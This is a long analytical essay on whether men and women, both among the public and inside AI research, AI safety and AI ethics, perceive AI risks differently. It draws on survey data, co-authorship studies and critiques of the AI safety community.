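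Agreeableness is a broad trait, however, and a person can be both kind and trusting. Results on particular harms to others are mixed. In the American study by Travis M., women were more concerned than men about autonomous weapons and inequality, but British women were less likely than men to name bias as a risk of AI. A study could measure concern for others more directly by asking about two versions of the same plan, one that threatens the respondent's own job and one that threatens a stranger's. If concern for others explains the gender gap, the gap should be at least as wide when the stranger's job is threatened.

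People who consider a danger equally likely can also differ in how much they worry about it. In *Gender Effects in Young Road Users on Road Safety Attitudes*, a study of more than 2,600 young people, women and men gave similar estimates of their risk of a road accident, but women were 0.42 standard deviations more concerned about it. Women may have imagined the consequences more vividly or cared more about them, or men may have been less willing to admit concern. Similarly, women could express more concern about AI than men even if both consider harm from it equally likely.

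### Whose judgement is better calibrated?

A person is well calibrated if the events they give a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time. If women are more risk-averse than men, or care more about the people who would lose their jobs, they may oppose a plan that men accept even if both groups are well calibrated. The same is true if women's jobs are more exposed to AI and each group is judging its own prospects.

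The familiarity explanation is the most favourable to men, since frequent users learn what AI does well and badly. But using a chatbot teaches people little about future unemployment and even less about extinction. Men in Quinnipiac's poll were overconfident about spotting fake videos, which suggests that self-rated knowledge is even weaker evidence than use that someone understands the risks. Women may be better informed about sexual deepfakes if they or their friends are more often the targets.

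Anxiety can make people exaggerate a danger, but it can also make them notice one that others ignore. Men's optimism needs explaining as much as women's worry does. For example, people whose careers and status depend on AI, most of whom are men, may discount evidence of its dangers, an instance of identity-protective cognition.

To find out who is better calibrated, researchers would have to ask for percentage forecasts of events whose outcomes will be known by a set date, then score the answers. A common measure, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), so lower scores are better. Suppose women on average give a 40% chance to some harm from AI, and men give 20%. If it happens, the women score 0.36 and the men 0.64. If it does not, the women score 0.16 and the men 0.04. Across many such events, both groups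 would average 0.22 if 30% happened. Women would score better if more than 30% happened, and men if fewer did.

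## Do men and women inside the field see the risks differently?

Comparing how men and women who already work on AI, or might do so, answer the same question is the better way to test whether the AI safety community's sex ratio affected its judgements. Polls of the public cannot show this, because people who join the community differ from the public in many ways besides gender. Suppose nine in ten members of a field are men, and the men on average give a 10% chance to some disaster. If the women also say 10%, the field's average is 10% whatever its sex ratio. If the women say 15%, the average is 10.5%, while a balanced field of the same kinds of people would average 12.5%. A gender gap among the public therefore affects the field's average only if it persists among the people who join.

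### Scientists and nuclear power

In the 1990s, researchers asked a similar question about nuclear power, which women feared more than men did. In *Risk Perceptions of Men and Women Scientists* (1997), Barke, Jenkins-Smith and Slovic tested whether scientific training explained the gap by surveying only scientists. They mailed questionnaires to randomly selected members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science's biological and physical science sections who lived in Colorado or New Mexico.

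Male scientists saw substantially less risk in nuclear technologies than female scientists did. Differences in scientific training and in attitudes to nature or technology did not explain the gap. Life scientists also saw more risk than physical scientists, and the effects of gender and field added up. For example, if being a woman added 0.3 points to a person's risk rating and being a life scientist added 0.4, a female biologist would rate the risk 0.7 points higher than a male physicist. The gender gap would be 0.3 points within each field, so it would not result from more women choosing biology.

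Other work by Slovic's group found a gender gap even among scientists who specialise in assessing risk. These results may not carry over to the AI safety community, because many people join it out of worry about AI, whereas people do not become biologists because of their views on nuclear power. The nuclear study is a closer precedent for AI researchers in general than for the safety community.

### AI experts in the Pew survey

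McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) compared AI experts with the public in the Pew Research Center report *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*. They listed authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences, emailed those living in the United States, and received 1,013 responses between August and October 2024, about 750 from men and 210 from women. Pew also asked 5,410 American adults many of the same questions in August 2024.

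| Answer | Male experts | Female experts | Gap in points | Men in the public | Women in the public | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI will affect the United States positively over 20 years | 63% | 36% | 27 | 22% | 12% | 10 |
| More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 53% | 30% | 23 | 15% | 7% | 8 |
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 11% | 24% | 13 | 46% | 55% | 9 |

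The gender gap was larger among experts than in the public on all three answers. This is partly because so few Americans are excited about AI that the public's gender gap in excitement can't be very wide. Odds, the number of people who give an answer for each person who does not, allow a fairer comparison. Men's odds of being more excited than concerned were nearly the same multiple of women's in both groups, 2.3 in the public and 2.6 among experts. The other two gaps were clearly wider among experts. Men's odds of expecting AI to have a positive effect on the country were 2.1 times women's in the public and 3.0 times among experts, and women's odds of being more concerned than excited were 1.4 times men's in the public and 2.6 times among experts.

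This is the opposite of what one would expect if the gap came mainly from women knowing less about AI or using it less. Of the experts, 98% had used a chatbot. Male experts were more likely than female experts to think AI would benefit them personally (81% vs. 64%), and women were more likely to want more control over how AI is used in their own lives (67% vs. 54%). With about 210 women in the sample, chance could produce gaps of about 7 points on most of these questions, so all of these gaps are probably real among the kind of experts who answered.

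Even so, outlook on AI differs more between experts and the public than between men and women. Only 24% of female experts were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 46% of men in the public. Female experts were also more likely than men in the public to expect AI to be good for the country.

Male and female experts may see the risks differently partly because they work in different disciplines. Pew's 21 conferences included NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, but also two conferences on the ethics and fairness of AI and a set of events for under-represented groups, among them Women in Machine Learning. If female respondents came more often from the ethics conferences, where people study the harm AI does, their field would help explain why they were less optimistic. Employers may matter too, since experts at universities were much more likely than those at companies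 to have little or no confidence that companies would develop AI responsibly (60% against 39%). Comparing men and women from the same conference and the same kind of employer would show how much of the gap remains.

The survey may also have response bias. Only 12% of the people on the list answered, and Pew did not weight the results because nobody knows the make-up of the profession. The low response rate would distort the measured gender gap if, for example, worried women were more likely to reply than worried men.

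McClain and colleagues asked whose experiences and views AI designers take into account. Among the experts, 75% said that designers considered men's views at least somewhat well, and 44% said the same about women's. At least 31% of the experts must therefore have said this about men's views but not women's, and women were only 21% of the sample, so women alone cannot account for the difference. The public also thought men's views were better represented, though about four in ten people were unsure. In follow-up interviews, which Pew doesn't treat as representative, one Black expert said that those excited about AI and investing in it were mainly men, while under-represented groups would be the first to lose their jobs to it.

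These answers show that many experts believe AI's designers overlook women, but not which risks the designers overlook or whether AI safety researchers do the same. Pew also asked experts mostly about everyday worries, such as inaccurate information, impersonation, bias and job loss, and not about extinction.

### Do women in AI research think catastrophe more likely?

The closest published evidence is *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman et al., 2022), a survey of researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with text and speech. Its analysis covers 327 people who had published at least two papers at the field's main conferences in the previous three years. Among women, 46% agreed that decisions made by AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war, compared with 36% of all respondents.

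Comparing women with all respondents understates the gap between women and men, because the overall figure includes women. Women were 25% of the sample and men 67%. If the remaining 8% answered like the average respondent, about 32% of men agreed, so the gap was about 14 points. With roughly 80 women and 220 men, chance could easily produce a gap of up to 12 points, so this gap is only just large enough to take seriously.

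The question also measured something weaker than a probability estimate, since people who give such a catastrophe a 1% chance and people who give it a 50% chance could both call it plausible. The question could also cover disasters with no loss of human control, such as an army letting a faulty system decide when to fire its missiles. Michael and colleagues reached only about 5% of eligible researchers, partly through Twitter and personal contacts, six months before ChatGPT came out.

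Which part of the field people work in seems to matter more than their gender. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), experts rated how much they agreed that people generally overstate the catastrophic risks of AI, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). AI safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and engineers 3.57. The standard deviation of all the answers was 1.19, so safety researchers were about 1.4 standard deviations from academics and 1.7 from engineers. The gender gap among the NLP researchers is equivalent to about 0.3 standard deviations.

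A survey that mixes these groups could therefore show a gender gap, or hide one, just because the groups have different shares of women. Suppose safety researchers give catastrophe a 30% chance and other AI researchers give it 10%, with no difference between men and women in either group. If 10% of the men and 4% of the women were safety researchers, the men's average would be 12% and the women's 10.8%. Men would appear more worried only because a larger share of them work in safety.

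AI Impacts, a project that has polled AI researchers since 2016, ran the largest recent survey of their views on extinction. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press account, describes the latest round, run in December 2024 and published in September 2026. The project invited people who had published at six leading venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and the project analysed 1,580 responses. On average, respondents gave an 18.3% chance that future AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier.

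Portfolio reports these estimates only for all the researchers together, so they could hide a gender gap in either direction. If a fifth of the 1,580 were women, comparing men's and women's answers would usually detect a difference of about 0.2 standard deviations, which is smaller than the gap among the NLP researchers. The comparison would have to use medians or the share of people above some threshold, because a few very high answers can pull up an average. Among all the researchers, 51% gave at least a 10% chance and 26% gave at least 25%.

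Portfolio also mentions a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when they could answer in their own words. The question measured their main concern, not how likely they thought an existential catastrophe was, so a gender gap in one survey need not appear in the other.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed people closer to AI safety. Its panel of 272 experts on AI risk included 184 men and 71 women, a ratio similar to that of effective altruists. The experts rated 24 risks in a Delphi study, in which people answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. For 18 of the risks, they saw more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if current practices continued. Catastrophic outcomes included more than a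 million deaths or financial losses above $100 billion, so the threshold was far below extinction.

The headline estimates pool the answers of men and women, but the researchers have published their data, so anyone can analyze the two groups separately. A comparison of 71 women with 184 men would usually detect a gap of about 0.4 standard deviations on a single risk. First-round answers would be the most useful, because the experts' answers could converge after they read each other's reasons. Across 24 risks, one or two would probably show a gap by chance.

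### Priorities among effective altruists

In the 2024 EA Survey, around 1,850 respondents rated how much of the effective altruism movement's resources each cause should receive. Their answers are more relevant to the claim that a mostly male community neglected some topics than to the claim that it misjudged the probability of disaster.

Pedersen and Moss estimated how priorities varied with each of age, ethnicity, gender, student status, year of joining and engagement, holding the others constant. Engagement, or how involved people considered themselves in the movement, was the best predictor. Highly engaged respondents rated AI risks, animal welfare and building the movement more highly, while less engaged respondents gave more weight to climate change and global health. Women and non-binary respondents rated climate change and mental health higher than men did. In *Which cause areas do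 Effective Altruism community members prioritize?*, a summary for Rethink Priorities, Ballan adds that women and non-binary respondents also rated global poverty higher, and describes these differences as small compared with the effect of engagement.

Pedersen and Moss do not list AI risks among the causes on which men and women differed. If the people who answered the cause questions had the same gender balance as the full EA Survey, they included about 1,270 men and 580 other people, which would usually be enough to detect a gap of about 0.15 standard deviations. Any gap on AI risks is therefore likely to be small, if the published highlights include every clear difference. Women may still rank AI lower relative to several other causes than men do, because they were more favourable to those causes.

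Respondents also divided the movement's resources among broad groups of causes. Men gave marginally more than women to longtermist causes, a category that explicitly included global catastrophic risks. The difference by engagement was much clearer. Highly engaged respondents gave 38.9% of resources to longtermist causes and 29.6% to present-day human causes such as global health, while less engaged respondents gave 29.7% and 45.8%.

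However, holding engagement constant may hide part of the gender gap, because engagement partly results from agreeing with the movement. A woman who thinks climate change deserves more money may go to fewer events once she realises that other members disagree, and she would then count as less engaged. If this happens to more women than men, part of the gender difference will appear in the model as an effect of engagement. Pedersen and Moss could check this by running the same model without engagement and comparing the two estimates for gender.

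### How alignment researchers and applicants want to work

AE Studio's 2024 survey is the only one discussed here that compares men and women within technical alignment research. Women were slightly less likely to see alignment as being about controlling AI systems rather than coexisting with them. They were also more likely to want researchers from other disciplines involved, and slightly less likely to think that alignment research requires a background in computer science, mathematics, physics, engineering or a similar field.

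These differences concern how to solve the problem and who should work on it, not how dangerous AI is. A researcher who favours control might monitor a model closely and restrict what it can do, in case it is hostile. One who favours coexistence might try to build a system whose interests are compatible with ours. Both could give the same probability to catastrophe. The results therefore bear on the claim that the sex ratio affected how the community responded to risk.

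The evidence is weak because only about a dozen of the respondents were women. If one of them had answered differently, the percentage for women would have changed by about 8 points, and the margin of error for a percentage in a group that small is about 28 points either way. A survey with so few women would usually detect only differences of at least about 0.8 standard deviations, roughly twice the gap in AI anxiety that Russo and colleagues found in Italy. AE Studio also asked dozens of other questions, so some differences between men and women are bound to appear by chance.

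AE Studio wrote that women had "meaningfully different views" and suggested recruiting more of them, but it described two of the three differences as slight. The case for recruiting more women doesn't depend on these differences, which are too uncertain to strengthen it much.

The same survey shows that men in the field were not complacent. More than 60% of alignment researchers supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI development, so even if every woman in the sample agreed, more than half of the men must have agreed too. More than 55% wanted alignment research to involve more disciplines, a view AE Studio found to be more common among women, so at least about half of the men must have shared it.

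The research fellowship MATS compared research interests in a larger sample of people who want to enter the field, 719 men and women who applied to its summer 2024 and winter 2024–25 programmes. Interest in interpretability skewed most towards men, and interest in AI governance skewed most towards women. Women were also more interested than men in cooperative AI, which studies how AI systems and people can work together and avoid conflict. MATS noted that this seemed to match AE Studio's finding on coexistence.

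The agreement between the two sources makes a real difference more plausible, but the applicants' training is a simpler explanation for their interests. MATS pointed out that software engineering and physics, which lead naturally to interpretability, are mostly male, while the humanities, which lead to governance, are about 60% women. Comparing men and women with the same degree would show whether gender matters beyond training. At the ratios MATS reported for those rounds, about 190 of the 719 applicants would have been women, so gaps of less than about 8 percentage points could be due to chance.

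Governance and cooperative AI are both part of AI safety, and people in both areas often work on catastrophic risks. A woman who prefers governance to interpretability may think that companies are likely to build dangerous systems unless governments stop them. Her choice is weak evidence that she would rather study sexual deepfakes or biased hiring software than catastrophic risks.

### How firm are the differences?

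It is well established that women who work in AI are less optimistic about it than their male colleagues. The gap is several times larger than chance would produce, though differences between disciplines may explain some of it. Among effective altruists, men and women probably do differ over climate change and mental health, but only slightly. The evidence that more women than men in NLP consider a catastrophe plausible is weak because the gap barely exceeds the margin of error and the data are old. The evidence for the three gender differences AE Studio reported is weaker still, and they should count as hypotheses to test in a larger survey.

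The most important question is whether women in the AI safety community give a higher or lower probability of extinction than the men they work with, and none of this evidence settles it. Support for a pause has also not been compared by gender inside the community, although women and men in the public have differed on it.

Detecting a gap of 0.3 standard deviations in a field with nine men for every woman would take about 100 women and 900 men, eight times as many people as AE Studio reached. Applicants to MATS would be easier to study, since MATS knew the gender of enough of them in its summer 2026 round to detect a gap of less than 0.2 standard deviations. It could ask future applicants what probability they assign to extinction and whether they would support a pause. Ideally it would do this anonymously and after making its decisions, because applicants might otherwise give the answers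 they think the mentors want.

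## Is the divide between AI safety and AI ethics also a gender divide?

Women who worry about AI can work in AI ethics instead of joining the AI safety community. People often picture women in AI ethics warning about bias and men in AI safety warning about extinction, and some of the best-known members of the two communities fit this picture. *Whose Safety?* reports that Rolling Stone asked Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, about risks that the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru had described in the paper that led to her departure from Google. He replied that AI surpassing humans was "a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination".

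A few famous people may not resemble the thousands who publish in each field. Whether the divide is also a gender divide depends on how separate the communities are and how many women work in each.

### How separate are the two communities?

Roytburg and Miller measured the divide by looking at who writes papers with whom. They collected 102,329 papers published between 2020 and 2025 at twelve conferences: four on machine learning, five on language processing, and three on ethics or trustworthy AI. They kept papers that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords, then used a language model to discard those that were mainly about something else. Of the remaining 6,442 papers, 2,874 matched only safety keywords, 2,959 matched only ethics keywords, and 609 matched both.

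They classified authors in the same way, by the keywords in all their papers, and linked any two who had written a paper together. They left out people with only one paper. Of the collaborations, 83.1% were between authors in the same camp. If the 1,233 authors with only safety keywords and the 1,003 with only ethics keywords had chosen co-authors at random from the whole group, about 50% would have been.

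Other results in the study make the divide look less severe. Just over half of the authors in the network (51%) matched keywords from both lists. Among pairs of researchers from different camps, 16.9% could reach each other through a chain of five or fewer collaborations, compared with 21.5% when camps were assigned at random. But the figure was lower still, at 15%, for pairs within AI ethics, which is itself a loose collection of groups.

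Roytburg and Miller also stress that a few people account for most of the connections between the two camps. Their abstract attributes more than 85% of these connections to 5% of papers, but the underlying table counts authors, not papers, and puts the share of the best-connected 5% at 88.1%. But when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the top 5% still accounted for 86.4%. Most of this concentration is therefore a normal feature of co-authorship, in which a few prolific people link everyone else.

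The two communities also share most of their conferences. *Whose Safety?* reports a newer census of 69,290 papers from ten conferences over the same years, in which a language model sorted papers by title and abstract. About 66% of the ethics papers and 97% of the safety papers appeared at general conferences on machine learning or language processing. Between 2020 and 2025, the annual number of safety papers grew from 34 to 1,282 and the number of ethics papers from 318 to 1,213, with safety overtaking ethics in 2025.

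Both studies show that safety and ethics researchers mostly work with others in their own group, but neither recorded the researchers' gender, so they don't show whether one group has more women.

### Who publishes in AI ethics?

*Are AI ethics conferences different and more diverse* (Acuna and Liang, 2021) provides the main evidence on gender by conference. Acuna and Liang compared 381 papers from FAccT and AIES, the two leading AI ethics conferences, with 14,179 papers from ten large computer science conferences, all from 2018 to 2020. They trained a language model to guess each author's gender and race from their name.

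Acuna and Liang estimated that men were 67.6% of authors at the AI ethics conferences (2.1 men per woman) and 78.8% at the other computer science conferences (3.7 men per woman). The 11-point gap is well outside the margin of error of about 6 points. Over the three years, men's share fell by about 12 points at the ethics conferences and 9 at the others, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

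Guessing gender from names can be inaccurate, especially for Chinese names, which often lose their gender markers in the Latin alphabet. Authors at Chinese institutions made up 19% of the computer science authors and hardly any of the ethics authors. If the model overstated men's share by 10 points among these authors, the computer science figure would be about 2 points too high, and the real gap would be 9 points instead of 11.

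*NLP needs Diversity outside of 'Diversity'* (Tint, 2026) avoided this problem by looking up each NLP researcher's pronouns in profiles, biographies and news articles. The sample was the 50 most relevant authors for each of 15 keywords in a search of the field's main archive. Women made up 34% of the 150 authors for "bias", "fairness" and "ethics", and 18% of the 600 authors for technical topics such as machine translation.

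The two methods have different weaknesses, but both put women at about a third of AI ethics researchers, a higher share than in AI generally. The idea that women dominate AI ethics may come from the prominence of women among its leaders. Cheong, Leins and Coghlan (2021), in *Computer Science Communities*, quote another researcher's view that the leading thinkers on bias in AI are mostly women. Their own count of author names found that women were 10% to 20% of authors in AI and 20% to 30% in NLP. They left out AI ethics because the field was still emerging.

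Racial diversity in AI ethics is also limited. At the conferences that Acuna and Liang studied, an estimated 52% of ethics authors were white, compared with 37% of computer science authors, and the share of Black authors was about the same (3.4% and 2.7%). Tafesse's *Blooming in Muddy Waters*, a year-long study of three AI ethics conferences, found that people of colour had done much to set the field's research agenda but remained underrepresented among participants.

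No study has counted women in AI safety and AI ethics using the same method. The nearest comparison is between authors at the ethics conferences, with about two men per woman, and the alignment researchers in AE Studio's small survey, with almost nine. If the true ratio in alignment research is as low as 5 to 1, the field is about as male as the technical topics in Tint's study, and AI ethics is the exception. Newcomers to safety are closer to the ethics authors, with 2.1 men per woman among the latest MATS applicants, although applicants are not published authors.

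If the two communities were the same size, and women made up a third of AI ethics and a tenth of AI safety, the common picture of women in ethics and men in safety would correctly place about 62% of people, compared with 50% by chance. It would correctly place 77% of the women but only 57% of the men.

Gender also cannot explain why the two camps so rarely write papers together. Ding and colleagues found that women in AI have more female co-authors than the average scholar does, so people may partly choose collaborators by gender. But even if women in the same invented communities wrote only with women, men wrote only with men, and nobody cared which camp a co-author belonged to, about 54% of collaborations would stay inside one camp, far below the 83% that Roytburg and Miller found.

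Researchers could measure the gender gap directly by using Tint's method to look up the 2,236 authors whom Roytburg and Miller placed wholly in one camp. A sample of that size would usually be large enough to detect a difference of 4 or 5 percentage points in the share of women. Until someone does this, it's fairly safe to say that AI ethics has a higher share of women than AI safety, but not how much higher.

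### Sexual deepfakes

Sexual deepfakes are a useful test of whether gender affected what each community worked on, because most victims are women, the harm is already happening, and either community could reasonably have worked on it.

The early technical agenda of AI safety did not cover sexual deepfakes. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), which Roytburg and Miller credit with turning philosophical worries into a research programme, listed five problems: harmful side effects, systems that exploit flaws in their reward, supervising systems when human feedback is scarce, exploring without causing damage, and coping with unfamiliar conditions. In all five, a system does something its designers did not want, whereas software that makes sexual deepfakes usually does what its user wants. Researchers of any gender who aim to make AI follow people's intentions therefore have little to fix,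 because the problem is the user's intention.

People in AI safety call this kind of problem misuse. It was one of the two risk categories at the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, along with loss of control. In the Chatham House article published that week, Amrit Swali noted that the summit's programme referred to "global inequalities" but never mentioned gender. The prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had spoken of terrorists and chemical and biological weapons. Swali argued that deepfakes belonged under misuse too, because more capable AI would help criminals make and spread them and would increase the sexual harassment of women and children.

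Swali wanted officials to consider how each risk affected women, not to abandon the summit's categories. Biological weapons, for example, can damage fertility, and medical AI had been more likely to miss liver disease in women than in men. She also made the distraction argument, but offered no evidence that attention to weapons had reduced attention to deepfakes. A summit on misuse could have discussed both.

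The summit's scope is another reason for the omission. The government defined the subject as "frontier AI", meaning highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day. A specialised image tool is enough to make a sexual deepfake, so a meeting about the most capable systems was likely to overlook much of the problem.

AI companies' risk frameworks have a similar scope. These documents set out which abilities in a new model would require the company to add safeguards or stop. *Whose Safety?* reports that they concentrate on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; and loss of control. Two go further. Nvidia's covers unlawful discrimination "at scale", and Cohere's covers harm from ordinary use, including discriminatory outcomes. Neither description mentions sexual deepfakes.

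Frameworks of this kind suit dangers that a future model might create, because the company sets a threshold, tests each model against it, and acts when one crosses it. Existing tools crossed any sensible threshold for sexual deepfakes years ago, so the approach fits that danger poorly. A company can still forbid sexual deepfakes in its terms of use, so their absence from its framework does not show that it tolerates them.

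The International AI Safety Report, which a panel of experts writes for governments, took a broader view, grouping risks into malicious use, malfunctions and wider effects on society. Roytburg and Miller criticise the 2025 edition, published little more than a year after the British summit, for largely neglecting bias and fairness. But its chapter on malicious use included a section on harm to individuals through fake content, which covered sexual deepfakes.

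Sexual deepfakes fit better under AI ethics than AI safety. Roytburg and Miller include "deepfakes", "online harassment", "gender bias" and "sexism" among their ethics keywords. This reflects how surveys of the two fields use the words, but it also means that a paper on sexual deepfakes would tend to count as ethics by definition, so the same classification cannot be used to show that safety researchers ignored the subject.

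The census in *Whose Safety?* provides a better measure. It recorded whether each abstract mentioned any harm that AI causes to people or social groups, regardless of the paper's field. Only 11% of the 2,182 safety papers did, compared with 78% of the 4,226 ethics papers. The share of safety papers framed as work on the victims of deepfakes is therefore at most 11%, and probably far lower, since the 11% includes every other kind of harm to people.

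Even in AI ethics, sexual deepfakes do not seem to have been a major subject. None of the census's 20 ethics topics was deepfakes or sexual abuse, while fairness and discrimination accounted for 42% of the ethics papers and privacy for 23%. Work on deepfakes could have been counted under privacy, misinformation (187 papers), or copyright, consent and the origin of content (190 papers), so the census does not show how much there was. Still, a crime that mostly affects women was not one of the main themes of AI ethics, at least at these conferences, despite the field's larger share of women.

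Much of the pressure for action came from outside both research communities, from commentators such as Swali and from lawmakers. The European Union will ban AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material from 2 December 2026. The ban is part of changes to its AI rules that came into force on 27 July, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). A ban doesn't depend on how capable a model is, so it avoids the problem with thresholds. Technical researchers may also have thought that such material called for laws and policing more than for new research.

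### Explanations that do not involve gender

Critics argue that the safety community overlooked harms like these because its members were unlikely to suffer them. But the divide between safety and ethics could also have come from differences in training, funding and ideas about which problems deserve attention.

People tend to study problems that suit their training. *Whose Safety?* reports that 94% of safety papers measured results automatically, for example with a benchmark, 38% examined the inner workings of models, and 1% studied people. Among ethics papers, the figures were 69%, 2% and about 10%. Computer scientists can test a model, but interviewing victims of deepfakes takes skills that social scientists are more likely to learn. Because the social sciences and humanities have more women than computing, AI ethics could have more women than AI safety even if men and women with the same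 training always chose the same subjects.

Two findings suggest that training is only part of the explanation. Acuna and Liang assigned each author to the field in which they had published most, and 70% of authors at the ethics conferences fell under computer science or AI, compared with 88% at the other conferences. Tint also found a large gender gap within NLP, a single discipline whose researchers share journals, conferences and much of their education. However, Tint did not record people's degrees, and NLP includes linguists as well as engineers, so some of that gap could still come from differences in training.

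Tint proposes several reasons why women in NLP might favour ethics. They may care more about unfairness because it affects them, feel more welcome among people who study it, or follow female role models. Male professors in technical areas may prefer male students. Large technology companies may also play a part, since they employ many of the leading women in AI and fund work that is more likely to discuss ethics. Tint says this last idea needs more direct research, and the explanations have not been tested against one another. They could explain why more women work in ethics, but not why ethics and safety became separate fields.

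Funding is a more plausible cause of that separation. Until around 2023, AI safety relied mostly on one donor. A funder that pays for alignment research will attract people who can do it, and most of them come from male-dominated fields, even if the funder has no preference for men. The number of safety papers in the census rose from 160 in 2023 to 580 in 2024, which is consistent with the arrival of new money but also with the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, which gave researchers a powerful new kind of system to study.

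In the same figures, the number of ethics papers nearly quadrupled between 2020 and 2025, so ethics research did not shrink as safety grew. At the machine-learning and NLP conferences, though, ethics had fallen to 4.2% of papers by 2025, while safety had reached 6.4%. These counts don't settle the complaint that safety takes resources away from ethics, because they can't show whether ethics lost grants or government attention that it would otherwise have had.

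Effective altruists have a further reason to choose safety. They try to work on large problems that few other people are working on, because an extra person can then make more difference. In 2020, the census had about nine ethics papers for every safety paper, so someone who followed this rule and considered extinction and discrimination equally important would have chosen safety. The rule could explain why men and women who accepted it would ignore sexual deepfakes, if they believed that lawyers, campaigners and ethics researchers were already dealing with the problem adequately.

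The rule fits the early years better than the recent ones. By 2025 these conferences had slightly more safety papers than ethics papers, so safety was no longer the neglected field there, yet it was still growing much faster. The rule is also poor at predicting what safety researchers publish. Only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers were mainly about biological risks, tests for dangerous abilities, deception by AI systems, or controlling systems that might be hostile, while 72% were about interpretability, alignment training or attempts to provoke harmful outputs. The census excludes preprints, workshops and forum posts, where much of the community's work on catastrophe appears, so these topics may be less neglected than they look. But judging by the published papers, safety researchers seem to follow their skills and the available jobs more than they search for the most neglected problem.

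Gender is hard to separate from these explanations because each may itself depend on gender. Men are more likely to study computing, and most of the people who set the safety community's priorities were men. In a survey of effective altruists, engagement with the movement predicted views on AI risk more clearly than gender did. This is evidence for ideas and recruitment over gender as explanations, but the survey could not show who had been put off joining by those ideas.

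A more direct test would compare men and women with the same degree and funding source. If women with computing degrees chose the same projects as their male classmates, the difference between the fields would come mainly from training. If they were much more likely to choose work on harm to people, gender itself would matter, and the share of safety papers that mention such harm should rise above 11% as more women enter the field.

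## Did the sex ratio bias which risks were emphasised and how they were weighed?

Critics have argued for a decade that people who warn of an AI catastrophe fear it partly because of who they are. In *Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem* (New York Times, 2016), Kate Crawford, a scholar of AI's social effects then at Microsoft, complained that warnings about machines smarter than humans had attracted millions of dollars, while algorithms already in use discriminated by sex and race. She wrote that the loudest voices were "affluent white men" and that "perhaps for them" the biggest threat was an artificially intelligent "apex predator", but that for people who already face bias, the threats are here.

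### The critics' argument

Set out in full, Crawford's argument has four premises:

1. The people with the most influence over the debate about catastrophic risks are mostly affluent white men.
2. The harms that AI already causes fall mostly on other people.
3. People give the most weight to dangers that threaten them personally.
4. Attention and money spent on catastrophe leave less for existing harms.

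If all four claims are true, the emphasis on extinction reflects who is in the field and harms people outside it. The argument is about wealth and race as well as gender, so even if it is sound, we could not use it to work out how much the sex ratio contributed.

Crawford and Calo (2016), in *There is a blind spot in AI research*, argued that fears about AI's future distract researchers from the real risks of systems already in use. This complaint about resources could be true whoever holds the fears.

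Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, a former longtermist, trace the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI as capable as people across all kinds of tasks, to a family of overlapping movements that includes effective altruism and longtermism. They call it the TESCREAL bundle, after the movements' initials. In a conversation published as Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Gebru recalled her anger when a "really homogeneous group of people" announced OpenAI as a way to save humanity. She said that concern for the far future suits billionaires because they can contribute their money and intellect without having to treat their workers better now. According to *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary from DAIR, the institute Gebru founded, sexism and other attitudes from twentieth-century eugenics remain widespread in the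 movement to build AGI. A field with equal numbers of men and women could hold the same attitudes.

Lazar and Nelson (2023), in *AI safety on whose terms?*, made a more moderate case. They argued that the technical agenda then dominant in AI safety could not answer critical questions, and that only a "sociotechnical" approach, which studies an AI system together with the people and institutions around it, could limit the dangers of advanced AI. Data & Society's *Why AI Safety Requires a Sociotechnical Approach* describes them as calling for attention to the values of diverse stakeholders. Their conclusion does not depend on the field being mostly male, because women with the same computing degrees might have pursued the same technical agenda.

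### Do the premises hold?

The claim about who dominates the debate is right about gender, since men far outnumber women among alignment researchers and MATS mentors.

The claim that AI's existing harms fall mostly on other people is less clear for gender than for disadvantage in general. Belshaw's *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism* quotes Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, listing low-wage workers, Black people, women, disabled people and people in countries close to climate catastrophe among those harmed. Women are the main targets of sexual deepfakes, but a well-paid female engineer may be safer from most other existing harms than a male warehouse worker. British men were also more likely than British women to name bias as a risk of AI.

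Extinction would kill everyone, so rich men are no more exposed to it than anyone else. But if people weigh dangers by their own exposure, extinction could be the largest danger left to someone who is otherwise safe. Suppose everyone has a 5% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe, a rich man has a 1% chance of serious harm from AI in some other way, and a poor woman has a 20% chance. If both rank dangers by the threat to themselves, he puts extinction first and she does not, though they agree on every number. Whittaker has something like this in mind when she objects to waiting until the most privileged people are in danger before counting a risk as big enough.

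But effective altruists do not rank causes by how much they are personally affected. In AE Studio's survey, they considered global health, animal welfare and research into which causes matter most to be the most promising areas. Few of them live in extreme poverty, and animal welfare work benefits other species. People who fund the relief of suffering they will never experience could in principle also fund help for victims of discrimination.

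A better explanation for their interest in extinction is that many of them rank causes by scale. Torres cites an estimate that 10<sup>58</sup> people could live in the future, against 1.3 billion people in poverty now. If one accepts that number and counts all lives equally, even a 1 in 10<sup>40</sup> chance of saving the future is worth 10<sup>18</sup> lives, over a hundred million times the present population. Women and men who accept these premises reach the same answer, though gender could still affect who finds the premises attractive.

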